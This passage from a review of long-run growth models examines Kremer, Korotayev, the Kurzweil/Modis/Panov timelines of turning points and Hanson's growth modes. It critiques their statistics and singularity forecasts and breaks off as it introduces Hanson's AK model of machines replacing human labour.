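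Roodman also objects to the statistics. Kremer's periods range from ten years to 700,000 years, and the regression applies the same simple rule to all of them. But a plague or a war changes the population and so all later growth, which means that a rule that is right for ten-year steps implies a more complicated rule for longer ones. That makes the standard error of 0.112 hard to trust.

Even a perfect fit would not show that people caused the acceleration. If ψ is 0 and φ is 4, the formula again gives a B of 1, so technology whose growth depends only on its own level would produce the same population history. Kremer rules this out because, with φ at 4, each doubling of technology would raise its growth rate eightfold, and nothing like that happened in the twentieth century. A skeptic could still say that φ was high in the past and has fallen since, but Kremer finds this less plausible because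 invention now relies more on earlier science than it used to.

### Regions cut off by the rising sea

Kremer's second test compares regions that lost contact when melting ice raised the sea over the land bridges around 10,000 BCE. If all the regions started with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more inventors and should have advanced faster. The last column of the table gives the densities Kremer calculated from the simple model, with the rate of invention set to match the Old World.

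| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 | People per km² | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmania lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and its people had lost the ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island, which covers about 680 square kilometres, the last inhabitants died some 4,000 years after the sea cut the island off. If technology were unrelated to land area, the two rankings would match for the four larger regions with a probability of 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

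This test avoids the main weakness of the first one, since a worldwide trend over time cannot explain why separate regions ended up with such different levels of technology. But there are only five cases, and larger regions have other advantages. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), Jared Diamond attributes much of the Old World's lead to its supply of plants and animals suitable for farming, and to an east–west shape that helped crops spread. Kremer's odds assume that the order of the regions would be random if population played no part, but if Diamond is right, it would not be random even then.

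The model predicts the ranking better than the sizes. It gives the Americas about a sixth of their actual density, and it matches the Old World only if population growth rises by 3.35 percentage points per billion people, nearly seven times the slope from the first test. If the starting population is 10 million instead of 4 million and sub-Saharan Africa is counted as a separate region, the figure for the Americas rises to about 0.2, which is still too low.

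### Compact models of the world system

The Russian researcher Andrey Korotayev (some records spell the name Korotaev) wanted a model simple enough to run through history step by step. Korotayev (2005), in *A Compact Macromodel of World System Evolution*, uses two equations:

dN/dt = a (bK − N) N

dK/dt = c N K

N is the population, K is the level of technology, and bK is the number of people it can support. In the first equation, population grows towards this ceiling, and in the second, the ceiling rises faster when there are more people. After choosing c to fit the data, Korotayev reports an R² (the share of the variation that a model accounts for) of 0.998 for 1650–1962 and 0.997 for 500 BCE–1962. For a run that starts around 25,000 BCE, the R² is 0.962.

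A second model, by Korotaev, Malkov and Khaltourina (2006), in *Introduction to social macrodynamics*, adds the economy. It replaces technology with S, the surplus per head, which is output per head minus the amount m that people need just to keep their numbers steady. For the period before the 1970s, the equations are

dN/dt = a S N

dS/dt = b N S

A larger surplus makes population grow faster, and a larger population makes the surplus grow faster. Dividing the second equation by the first gives dS/dN = b/a, so S rises in a straight line with N, and in the long run it is roughly (b/a) N. Putting this into the first equation gives

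dN/dt = b N²

This is the simple hyperbola, N = 1 / (b(t₀ − t)). World output is the subsistence part plus the surplus part:

G = m N + S N

Since S and N each follow a hyperbola with the same t₀, their product follows a squared hyperbola. The subsistence part of output grows more slowly, so this product eventually makes up most of output. Output therefore grows faster than population, because each person produces more as the number of people rises.

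Korotayev and Malkov (2012), in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, checked this against the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates for the years 1 to 1973.

| Data | Curve | R² | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | hyperbola | 0.9991 | 2014 |
| Population | squared hyperbola | 0.9963 | 2065 |
| World output | hyperbola | 0.9956 | 1987 |
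| World output | squared hyperbola | 0.9986 | 2006 |

In each case the curve the model predicts fits better, but the differences in R² are tiny, even though the choice of curve moves the singularity by two to five decades. R² is a poor guide here because it measures errors in absolute terms, so the last century or two dominate. For the year 1, the squared hyperbola gives a world output of about $4.4 billion in 1990 dollars, or $26 for each of 170 million people, when bare subsistence is around $400. The near-perfect R² does not reveal this error. The full formula for G corrects much of it, because almost all output in the year 1 was subsistence.

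The end dates also make the models look more accurate than they are. Korotayev knew when growth had stopped following the curve, and ended the population runs in 1962 and the output fit in 1973. A more exact version of the output fit puts the singularity on 23 July 2005, which had already passed when the 2012 paper appeared.

### Did the world share its ideas?

All these models treat humanity as one population, but for most of history people in Tasmania or Hawaii could not have learned anything from people in China. Korotayev takes this objection seriously and gives an example. Suppose the world's population grows fourfold but lives in four completely isolated groups. Together they may produce four times as many inventions, but nobody has access to more than a quarter of them, so technology grows no faster than before.

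Korotayev replies that isolated peoples were too few to matter. By the start of the first century CE, more than 90% of the world's people lived in a belt across Eurasia and North Africa where crops, animals and tools had been spreading for millennia. Iron-working spread across this belt in a few centuries. Kremer similarly argues that even slow diffusion is enough if the model covers long enough periods.

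The archaeological evidence supports this reply well. Korotayev's later essay, *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Development*, goes further and treats the hyperbolic trend itself as a sign that most people already belonged to a single system. That argument is circular if the connections between people are also the reason for trusting the model.

The fitted constants are a problem for the reply as well. Before 500 BCE the regions had less contact, so each person should have added less to the technology available to everyone. But the best-fitting value of c for 10,000–500 BCE is 0.32, about eight times the value for the period after 500 BCE. Korotayev takes the change as a sign that the world system was transformed in the first millennium BCE. The spread of farming into thinly settled land is a simpler explanation, since it would have let population grow quickly without many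 new inventions. More recently, in *World dynamics as an object of modeling*, Malkov, Korotayev and Davydova replaced the single smooth curve with a model in which farming societies move in cycles and near-hyperbolic growth occurs only in the industrial era.

### When riches stopped becoming people

The demographic transition broke the loop because extra output no longer led to extra people. At first, population grew faster, because death rates fell before birth rates did. Roodman cites United Nations figures showing that the worldwide average number of children per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s.

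In Kremer's fuller model, rising incomes eventually end hyperbolic growth. Population now takes time to respond to income. As technology improves faster, population has to grow faster to keep incomes from rising, but people have the extra children only if they are slightly better off, so incomes rise slowly. Above a certain income, people have fewer children, partly because their time is worth more and partly because they spend more on schooling. Population growth therefore has a maximum, and once technology improves too fast for population to keep up, incomes rise quickly and birth rates fall.

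Korotaev and colleagues get a similar result by adding literacy. *Analytical properties of a three-compartmental dynamical demographic model* (2015) gives their equations, in which L is the share of people who can read:

dN/dt = a N S (1 − L)

dS/dt = b N S

dL/dt = c S L (1 − L)

While few people can read, 1 − L is close to 1 and population grows hyperbolically, as before. The growing surplus pays for schooling, and educated women have fewer children, so population growth falls towards zero as L approaches 1. Dividing the first equation by the third shows that N is proportional to L^(a/c), so population has a ceiling. If a equals c, a population in which a quarter of the people can read can double only twice more. As population nears its ceiling, the surplus per head grows exponentially, at a rate of b times the final population, and the singularity disappears. The equations describe the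 transition but don't explain it, because the effect of literacy on births is assumed.

Economists developed unified growth theory to explain why parents changed their behaviour. Its best-known model, by Oded Galor and David Weil (2000), covers the Malthusian era, the industrial revolution and the demographic transition with one set of equations. At first, technology changes so slowly that schooling brings little benefit, and parents who become richer have more children. The growing population speeds up invention, and faster technological change makes education more valuable. Parents eventually respond by having fewer children and educating each one more. Technology can keep advancing after that because better education makes up for slower population growth.

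The economist Charles Jones gives more weight to institutions in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (1999). In his model, more people produce more ideas, which support a larger population. But a rise in the share of output that goes to inventors, for instance through better property rights, contributes most to the take-off. Jones takes the population figures from Kremer, so the model's fit to them is not an independent check on Kremer's results.

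Institutions are also the basis of an objection to the idea that invention depends on population size. The Russian modeller S. V. Tsirel notes that most inventions came from a few places at particular times, such as ancient Greece, Song China and Renaissance Italy, while huge regions invented very little. Kremer agrees that institutions may explain most of the differences between countries and over short periods, but expects their effects to average out over thousands of years. That is reasonable if good institutions come and go at random, but less convincing for the industrial revolution, a single event that accounts for much of the acceleration in the data.

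The simplest version of the loop has also failed in a second way since 1960. The world now has about 2.7 times as many people, so if φ and ψ were both 1, technology should be improving 2.7 times as fast. Productivity growth in the leading economies has instead stayed level or slowed. Kremer shows that lower values of φ can fit both the ancient and the modern record. If productivity grows by 2% a year while population grows by 1%, and B was 1 in the past, then φ is 0.4 and ψ is 1.2. With those values, productivity grows twice as fast as population in the long run, so productivity growth gradually stops if population stops growing.

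### Machines in place of people

Scott Alexander (2019), a psychiatrist and blogger, thinks the slowdown in population growth cancelled the singularity von Foerster had calculated. Industrial machines made up for some of the missing people by replacing muscle, but they did not invent anything. In his essay *1960*, Alexander argues that machines able to do research could restore the feedback loop, because AI would let people turn money into researchers directly. He credits most of the ideas to a conversation with the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

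The Malthusian model shows why machine researchers could restore hyperbolic growth. There, the number of people is total output divided by the cost of keeping one person alive. If an economy spends a fixed share of its output on machine researchers, their number is that spending divided by the cost of running one. The two relations have the same form, but adding machine researchers doesn't involve the twenty years a person takes to grow up. If better technology also makes the machines cheaper, the effect is stronger than it was with people.

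But having the same form does not guarantee explosive growth. Roodman converts a well-known estimate of how much harder American research has become since 1930 into a φ of about −2.1. With ψ at 1 and land as important as in Kremer's farming economy, the scale effect is −0.03, which is too low for any acceleration. In Kremer's version with capital, where land receives only a tenth of income, the same φ gives a scale effect of 0.69 and a singularity. Whether machine researchers would restore hyperbolic growth therefore depends heavily on how much the economy still needs inputs in fixed supply.

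## Timelines of turning points from the galaxy to the computer

Kremer's population estimates go back only a million years. To look for acceleration over billions of years, a few writers have used turning points instead, such as the origin of life, the first stone tools and the printing press. They list and date the major ones, measure the gap between each and the next, and take the inverse of each gap to get a rate in turning points per year. They then fit a curve to these rates.

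*The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (Korotayev, 2018) reprints a list of turning points by the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis. The list dates farming to 11,000 years before 2000, and the wheel and writing to 4,907 years before 2000. The gap of 6,093 years gives a rate of about 0.00016 turning points a year. The gap between the Industrial Revolution and modern physics is 125 years, which gives a rate of 0.008 a year, about fifty times as high.

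### The lists of Kurzweil, Modis and Panov

Ray Kurzweil made such lists famous. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) includes several charts that plot the time to the next event against the time before the present, one of them titled "Countdown to Singularity". They illustrate his law of accelerating returns, which says that each technology helps people build the next. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) extends the law to biological evolution and describes the result as "double" exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

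Korotayev could not trace the data behind one of the charts and used another, which Kurzweil had taken from Modis. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis 2024) draws on thirteen sources for 28 milestones. The sources include Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, a list by the Nobel Prize-winning biochemist Paul Boyer, and one that Modis drew up with the neuroscientist Eric Schwartz. Modis grouped events that fell close together and averaged their dates, so one milestone covers DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy and the Second World War. The milestones start with the Big Bang, which Kurzweil left out, and end in 1995 with the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome.

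The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a separate list in Moscow at about the same time. It has 20 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life four billion years ago to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. Of the 30 works Panov consulted, 18 were by Russian scientists and nine were Russian translations of Western works.

### A hyperbola where Kurzweil saw an exponential

Korotayev fitted a power law to the Modis series, with t as the calendar year:

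rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)^1.003

The R² is 0.9989. For Panov's series the fit is

rate = 1.886 / (2027 − t)^1.01

with an R² of 0.9991. Because both exponents are so close to 1, the formulas have a simple meaning: each transition comes when about half of the remaining time has gone. Two billion years before the singularity there is about one transition per billion years, 2,000 years before it one per millennium, and 200 years before it one per century.

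This growth is faster than exponential because the doubling time keeps shrinking. On the Modis curve, the doubling time is half of the time left until 2029, so it was about 515 years in the year 1000 and 14 years in 2001. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that the rate was doubling about once a decade, which is fairly close to the curve's figure for that year. But if the rate had doubled every decade since 1000, it would have grown by a factor of about 10^30, and a single transition in the Middle Ages would have taken far longer than the age of the universe. In Kurzweil's own account, major shifts took a century or two in 1000 and a few years by 2001, which is roughly a 50-fold increase in the rate, averaging one doubling every 180 years. His figures therefore require a doubling time that has shrunk a great deal, which his "double exponential" allows, though without a finite-time singularity.

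Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of horizontal axis. Modis plots the rate against the milestone's number instead of the year. If every gap is half as long as the one before, the rate doubles with each milestone, which is exponential growth per milestone. But the gaps add up to a finite total, so the rate follows a hyperbola when plotted against calendar time. In Modis's exponential fit, the rate rises by a factor of 2.1 per milestone, and infinitely many milestones would occur before about 2022.

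The two singularity dates are only two years apart, but this agreement is partly luck, as Korotayev concedes. Panov had got 2004 from the same list by assuming that each phase was shorter than the last by a constant factor, which he estimated at 2.67. The date also depends almost entirely on the last few entries, because moving it twenty years later adds a quarter to the time remaining at the 1950 milestone but less than 0.2% to the time remaining at the start of farming. Harper (2020), in *Fresh Look at the Global History*, reviews a volume of essays on the subject in which one contributor's model puts the singularity in 3930. Another contributor, the economist Graeme Snooks, argues that the true long-run trend is exponential.

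### Explosion, slowdown or decline

Kurzweil expects the acceleration to continue. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he forecasts AI that can do everything a person can by 2029, and a singularity by 2045, when people who have merged with machines will be a billion times as intelligent. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil predicts that the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. The total is 20,460 years if the rate doubles every decade, from twice the 2001 rate in the first decade to 1,024 times in the tenth.

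Korotayev reads the same curve as a sign that acceleration is about to end. His main evidence is world population, which followed a hyperbola with nearly the same singularity date but departed from it decades before that date. In *The Singularity in Big History*, Korotayev and David LePoire interpret the date as an inflection point, after which change continues but slows. LePoire points to more expensive energy, fewer fundamental discoveries in physics and the cost of protecting the environment. He adds that at the inflection point of a learning curve, half the discoveries are still to come.

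This seems more plausible than an infinite rate, but the lists don't support it. A transition has a rate only once the next one has occurred, so the last rate in each series is for 1950. Evidence of any later slowdown has to come from other data, and a hyperbola fitted to the lists would look the same with or without one.

Modis thinks the peak has already come. He assumes that all the milestones are equally important and defines importance as the complexity a milestone adds, multiplied by the time until the next one. The added complexity is then inversely proportional to the gap between milestones, which makes it the same quantity as Korotayev's rate. He fits it with the bell-shaped curve for the speed of logistic growth and finds a maximum in the 1990s. He says an exponential fits about as well except at the last point, so the case for a peak rests mainly on one gap, the 45 years from 1950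 to 1995.

The competing curves give different dates for the next milestone after 1995. Modis's exponential curve gave 2009, with four more milestones by 2021. Korotayev's hyperbola gives about 2012, then 2020, 2024 and 2026. Modis's logistic curve gave 2033. In the early 2020s, Modis saw no new milestone of comparable importance and took this as confirmation of the logistic curve.

Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, then counted AI as a milestone and dated it to 2023. The exponential curve had forecast a milestone 14 years earlier, the hyperbola 11 years earlier and the logistic curve ten years later. Modis keeps the logistic curve but now expects the next milestone around 2050–2052 instead of 2078. None of the forecasts did well, but their errors depend on which events Modis counts as milestones, and counting the smartphone would make the exponential forecast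 nearly right.

### How an even history can seem to accelerate

People remember recent events in finer detail, and this alone can produce a hyperbola. Suppose one important event happened every year for 100,000 years, so history did not accelerate. Someone compiling a timeline includes each event with probability 2/x, where x is its age in years. An event from 20 years ago has a 10% chance of making the list, and one from 2,000 years ago has a 0.1% chance.

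| Years before the compiler's time | Events that happened | Events listed, on average | Average gap in the list (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–100 | 90 | 4.6 | 20 |
| 100–1,000 | 900 | 4.6 | 195 |
| 1,000–10,000 | 9,000 | 4.6 | 1,950 |
| 10,000–100,000 | 90,000 | 4.6 | 19,500 |

Events appear in this list at a rate of 2/x, where x is the time before the compiler wrote the list. This is almost exactly Korotayev's formula, but it puts the singularity on the day of writing, so a compiler with the same habit in 1500 would have found a singularity in 1500.

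The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber raised this possibility about his own timeline, which appears in *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007). The timeline starts about 41,000 years ago, when modern humans began to spread from Africa, and halves the remaining time at every step until it converges around 2040. Each date fits this pattern to within about 10%. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber asks whether the apparent convergence is only a by-product of how people allocate memory to the past. He suggests that societies may give equal space in their memory to ever longer periods, which is the rule in the table. He also warns that he may have picked out the patterns that suited him, because he was born in 1963 and would like to live to see the singularity.

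Modis also saw a pattern in an early version of the list before settling on a method, and after that first look he adopted the hypothesis that a single law covers all of history. Korotayev points out that neither Modis nor Panov tried to fit the equation that turned out to work so well. They are therefore unlikely to have adjusted dates to suit it, but anyone who sets out to list the turning points of history already expects them to be closer together towards the present.

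The plots make the fit look better than it is. The gap after an event can't be longer than the event's age, so an event from 50 years ago has a gap of at most 50 years, while one from a billion years ago can have a gap of hundreds of millions. If the dates range from decades to billions of years, a plot of gap against age on logarithmic axes will look roughly like a straight line for almost any list. For 27 dates picked at random over the same range as the Modis list, with every tenfold stretch of time equally likely to contain a date, the R² would typically be about 0.97.

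The Modis series does better than that, so its gaps are more regular than random ones, though less regular than an R² of 0.9989 suggests. On Korotayev's curve, each gap should use up about 49% of the remaining time. In the series, the share ranges from 34% after the first mammals to 75% after the first stone tools, and the typical error in a gap is about 20%.

Modis averages the dates of events that fall close together, which removes the shortest gaps and probably accounts for some of the regularity. In the 2025 version, Modis finds these clusters by sorting 128 events into time bins that get wider in proportion to their age. Events ten years apart can therefore stay separate in the twentieth century but not in the Stone Age.

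### Do separate lists agree?

Modis raises the memory objection himself. In a 2012 essay that he later quotes, he recalls someone telling him that Facebook was as important as the Internet, and wonders whether people a thousand years from now will have heard of either. He replies that a handful of the most important events should still be remembered. He adds that his forecasts depend mostly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for people to have forgotten anything so important. This is a fair defence of the recent dates, but it doesn't support the claim that one curve covers billions of years, because he also says that the older milestones barely affect the fit.

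Korotayev relies on the agreement between Modis's and Panov's lists. He doubted both at first, and he still has many complaints about their choice of events and dates. He changed his mind when the lists, which share no sources, gave nearly the same equation. Modis and Panov did not know of each other's work, and only one entry, the origin of life, has roughly the same name and date in both lists. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten entries and Panov seven, and they match poorly.

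The compilers seem to have worked independently, but this doesn't rule out a shared bias. Both were scientists writing around 2000, and both relied on textbooks and reference works by people who lived in the same century. If recency bias caused the curve, two such lists would show the same curve even if they had few events in common, which is what Korotayev found. If history really had a series of about 25 outstanding transitions, careful compilers should have found mostly the same ones. The low overlap shows that neither compiler copied the other, but it also makes it less likely that such a series exists.

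One published version of the Modis list swaps the labels for farming and techniques for starting fire, which puts farming 19,200 years before 2000. The misprint doesn't affect the fit, which uses only the dates.

Other lists add less independent support than they seem to. The historian Akop Nazaretyan cites Snooks, Panov and Kurzweil as three researchers who found the same law independently, but Kurzweil's best-documented chart plots the Modis list. The newer Modis list includes 25 milestones from ChatGPT. Modis checked and edited them, but a chatbot trained on existing texts will tend to repeat earlier compilers' choices.

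Korotayev also sees support in von Foerster's population equation, because its exponent and singularity date are nearly the same. However, von Foerster's hyperbola describes the number of people, while the other describes the rate of new transitions, whose total number therefore grows only logarithmically. Alexey Fomin has proposed a link between the two. He calculates that population grew by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8 between successive revolutions on Panov's list. If every revolution requires population to multiply by the same factor, hyperbolic population growth produces a hyperbolic rise in the rate of revolutions. This is the best reason to think the pattern is more than an artifact of memory, but it covers only the human part of the list and depends on Panov having picked the right revolutions.

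### A singularity that disappears when time moves in steps

Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, derive the same curve from a model in which new things come from combinations of old ones. The idea goes back to the biologist Stuart Kauffman, who called everything that is one step away from what already exists the "adjacent possible". If M things exist, any group of them might combine into something new. Larger groups combine less easily, so the model gives a group of i things the weight α^i, with α between 0 and 1. Adding up all the groups gives approximately (1+α)^M. In continuous time,

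dM/dt = ν (1+α)^M = ν e^(βM)

where ν sets the time scale and β is the logarithm of 1+α. Write ρ for dM/dt, the rate of new arrivals. Differentiating once more gives

dρ/dt = β ρ²

which is the simple hyperbola, with the solution

ρ = 1 / (β (t* − t))

where t* is the date of the singularity. The fit to the Modis series gives a β of 0.513, so the number on top of Korotayev's fraction should be 1/0.513, or 1.95, close to the 2.054 he found.

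The singularity appears only in the continuous version. Steps of fixed length remove it, as in Roodman's stepwise economy, so the calculation can continue past any date. Bellina and colleagues consider the stepwise version the realistic one because transitions arrive one at a time. They also reject the idea that the singularity date marks the start of a slowdown. Their equation contains no limit on resources or anything else, so it cannot predict when one will take effect.

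Their continuous fits put the singularity at 2058 ± 18 years for the Modis series and 2016 ± 3 years for Panov's. The first date is twenty years too late, because they count back from 2020 the ages that Modis counts back from 2000. Correcting this gives 2038. The same correction moves their stepwise forecast for the next milestone from 2045 to 2025, and for the one after from 2065 to 2045, which is later than the continuous fit's corrected singularity. The 2025 forecast is two years from the date Modis chose for AI, closer than any of the earlier forecasts, but one match with a date chosen by judgement is a weak test.

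The model shows that a simple rule can produce a hyperbola, but not that this rule produced the list of milestones. It is hard to say what combining the Milky Way with the origin of sexual reproduction would mean. Bellina and colleagues say they let all the milestones combine with one another because they know of no specific mechanism behind them.

They also apply the model to United States patents, which clerks record as inventions happen, so nobody has to decide centuries later which ones mattered. The number of patents has grown exponentially since the late nineteenth century, with no sign of a singularity. Patents differ enormously in importance, so counting them is a poor way to measure turning points, but they are the only record of innovation here that was not selected in hindsight.

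## Hanson's sequence of growth modes

Economists usually describe the growth of world output over the last half-century as exponential. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (2000) asks whether all of history might be a series of such periods, with the growth rate jumping from one to the next. He calls these periods growth modes and finds three in two million years of world output: hunting, farming and industry. In each mode, output grew about a hundred times as fast as in the one before. Hanson writes that this "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, in which the economy would double in days. According to Roodman, nobody had studied output, as opposed to population, over so long a period before.

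### Adding exponentials together

The simplest version of the model is a sum:

Y(t) = Y₁ 2^(t/D₁) + Y₂ 2^(t/D₂) + …

Each term is a mode, D is its doubling time, and Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the sizes of the modes at date zero. A fast mode can start out so small that the slow ones make up nearly all of output for thousands of years. The growth rate of total output stays near the slow rate, rises as the fast mode catches up, and then levels off at the fast rate. Each term grows at a constant rate, so output is finite at every date.

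In a draft of May 2000, Hanson fitted a sum of exponentials to 54 estimates of world output. Most of the estimates come from the economic historian Brad DeLong, but for prehistory Hanson used newer genetic evidence, which suggests a population of about 10,000 two million years ago. The fit needs four terms, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. Hanson has no good interpretation of the 58-year term. It seems to be needed because a plain sum switches modes too quickly. A new mode's weight in the growth rate rises from 10% to 90% in about 6.3 of its doublings. With a 15-year doubling time, that takes less than a century, which is shorter than the industrial revolution took.

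Hanson therefore prefers a version that combines an old mode x and a new mode y with what economists call a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

With a = 1 this is the plain sum. For other values, the new mode takes about 6.3/a of its doubling times to take over. The switch is sharp when a is above 1, which means the modes replace each other, and gradual when a is below 1, which means they support each other. For farming, the best fit is a = 2.4, which gives a transition of about 2,400 years. Hanson finds this reasonable because farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour. For industry, the best fit is a = 0.094, which gives a transition of about 420 years. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industrial technology improved farming.

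| Mode | Doubling time | Start of dominance | Speed-up over the mode before | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 152 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 246 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144 times | 9.2 by 2000 |

The last column compares output at the end of each mode with what the earlier modes alone would have produced. The speed-up for hunting uses the growth of animal brains as the earlier mode. The largest brains doubled in size about every 34 million years after animals became common 550 million years ago.

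Hanson reports an average error of 1.7% for the CES version and 1.8% for the sum, against 10% for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. The comparison is a little unfair to the hyperbola, because both of Hanson's versions have eight adjustable constants and a simple hyperbola has at most three. These percentages are almost certainly errors in the logarithm of output. With a doubling time of 909 years, output should have roughly doubled in the thousand years before the year 1. In Kremer's table, population more than tripled over that period and then grew by only 12% in the next four centuries, and no steady exponential could stay within 2% of figures like these.

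### Extrapolating to a fourth mode

To predict the speed of the next mode, Hanson assumes that its speed-up will resemble the earlier ones. The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years is about 329 weeks. Dividing this by the earlier speed-ups of 246, 152 and 144 gives a next doubling time of 1.3, 2.2 or 2.3 weeks.

To date the next transition, Hanson assumes that modes last a similar number of doublings. Counting doublings of total output, industry had already doubled more times by 2000 than farming or hunting did, so the transition should have come in 1976 or 1996. Using the 16 doublings of brains instead would put it in 2072. Hanson also counts doublings of the industrial term alone, starting in 2020, when it overtakes the farming term. At 6.3 years per doubling, matching farming's 7.6 doublings would take about 48 years. This method gives 2067 based on farming, 2075 based on hunting and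 2120 based on brains.

The two counts disagree because a is very low for industry. At that value, the modes strengthen each other so much that their combined output in 2000 is over 500 times what farming alone would produce, even though the industrial term is only about a ninth of the farming term. The formula fits the data, but it's hard to say what a farming economy without industry, or industry without farming, would mean in 2000.

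If the next transition were as gradual as the industrial one, it would last about 67 doublings (6.3/0.094) of 2.3 weeks each, or about three years. In Hanson's example, growth first rises noticeably in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did from two million BCE to 2040.

### How the list of modes changes the answer

The estimate of one to two weeks looks precise, but it depends on which modes Hanson counts and on the 6.3-year doubling time.

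| Choice of modes | Speed-ups | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Brains, hunting, farming, industry at 6.3 years | 144 to 246 | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
| Brains left out | 144 and 246 | 1.3 or 2.3 weeks |
| Farming left out | 152 and 36,000 | 2.2 weeks or 1.5 hours |
| Industry split into 58-year and 15-year modes | 4 to 270 | 3 weeks to 4 years |
| One industrial mode at 15 years | 60 to 250 | 3 weeks to 3 months |

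Leaving out farming is historically wrong, but it shows that the method cannot by itself determine how many modes there were. Splitting industry is a more realistic change, since it comes from Hanson's own four-term fit. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message that announced the idea, Hanson (1998) gave a range of one month to four years and expected the change within about 50 years.

The 6.3-year doubling time is also a projection. World output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. In the CES version, growth was still slower than projected because the industrial transition was only half complete. Its formula gives a doubling time that falls from about 14 years in 2000 to 12.5 in 2020. In Roodman's data, the doubling after 2000 took 19 years.

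Part of this gap comes from how DeLong measured output. DeLong (1998) estimated that three-quarters of world spending went on goods that did not exist in 1800, and "somewhat arbitrarily" multiplied output per head since then by an extra factor of four to allow for this. That factor adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth when spread evenly over two centuries. Adding the same amount to growth after 2000 would give a doubling time of 16 years, still longer than the formula implies. The predicted acceleration has not yet appeared, and without it the next doubling time is weeks to months instead of one or two weeks.

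Hanson's IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008) mixes the two figures. It starts from a 15-year doubling time and a speed-up of 60 to 250 times, and concludes that the economy would double in a week to a month. Dividing 15 years by 60 to 250 gives three weeks to three months. A starting doubling time of about six years would give a range closer to the published one.

*How Far Will We Fall?* (2026) gives Hanson's most recent figures, in which industry has doubled every 20 years for the past 140 years. It also adds a mode before brain growth, in which genomes doubled in size every 400 million years. Brains doubled only about 11 times as fast as genomes, and a speed-up of that size after industry would give a doubling time of 21 months. Hanson still expects the next mode to double every month or less, but only the largest of the four speed-ups in these figures would give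 a doubling time of a month. Industry would end around 2046 if it lasted eight doublings, as hunting and farming did, or around 2166 if it lasted 14, as brain growth did.

The timing is uncertain even with the modes held fixed. When Hanson refitted the CES version to data up to 1900 only, the new doubling time hardly changed, at 6.4 years, but the date when industry overtakes farming moved from 2020 to about 2060. This also delays the later forecasts by about 40 years. Hanson prefers the CES version even though the sum of four exponentials did better on the same test. The sum of exponentials predicted 35-fold growth in output from 1900 to 2000 and the CES version predicted 22-fold, compared with 37-fold in the data.

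Two or three past speed-ups would be very little evidence even if everyone agreed on them. If each is an independent draw from one fixed distribution, as Hanson assumes, a fourth draw has a 1 in 2 chance of falling between the lowest and highest of the first three. With only the two human transitions, the chance that the next falls between them is 1 in 3. So the next doubling time has at best an even chance of falling within the range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Metaculus' *Phase transitions and AGI* more cautiously estimates that a mode lasts about ten doublings, give or take a factor of two. At 20 years per doubling, starting in 1886, the industrial mode would end between 1986 and 2286.

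### Why there might be another mode

Every term in Hanson's formula is present from the start and grows at its own rate, and fitting the formula to data estimates when each term became large enough to matter. The formula has no mechanism that makes a new mode appear. In the mailing-list discussion *Singularity* in 1998, the programmer Hal Finney objected that it was hard to give the extrapolation much credence without a model of why such jumps happen.

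*The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (Hanson, 2004) suggests that each mode needs the one before it to reach a certain size. It may have taken large enough brains to start culture, a dense enough population of hunters to start farming, and enough farmers to start industry. This explains why faster growth did not start earlier, but it doesn't identify the next threshold. The forecast of the date also requires thresholds to be evenly spaced, and there is no reason for them to be.

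More specifically, Hanson proposes that machines able to replace human labour could speed up growth. In the IEEE Spectrum article, he argues that improving a single industry could not speed up the whole economy much, because each industry is a small part of it. Even radical nanotechnology would mostly cheapen the capital used in manufacturing, less than 10% of the American economy. Wages, by contrast, make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries.

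Machines have been replacing workers for centuries without such a jump because, Hanson argues, they have taken over a few tasks at a time, which usually made the remaining human work more valuable. If machines came close to human ability on most tasks at once, a small further improvement would let them take over a huge number of jobs. Hanson thought this was most likely to happen with emulations, which are computer models of particular human brains, but the argument applies to any machine with similar abilities.

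He expects faster growth from then on, partly because machine workers, like machine researchers, would not need twenty years to grow up and would get cheaper as computing did. A larger market for computers would also bring more research on them. None of this requires machines to become more intelligent than people.

In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson reduces the argument to the economists' AK model. Factories can already double their physical capital in weeks or months, he says, but more machines are of little use without more workers. If factories could make the workers too, output would be proportional to capital:

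Y = A K

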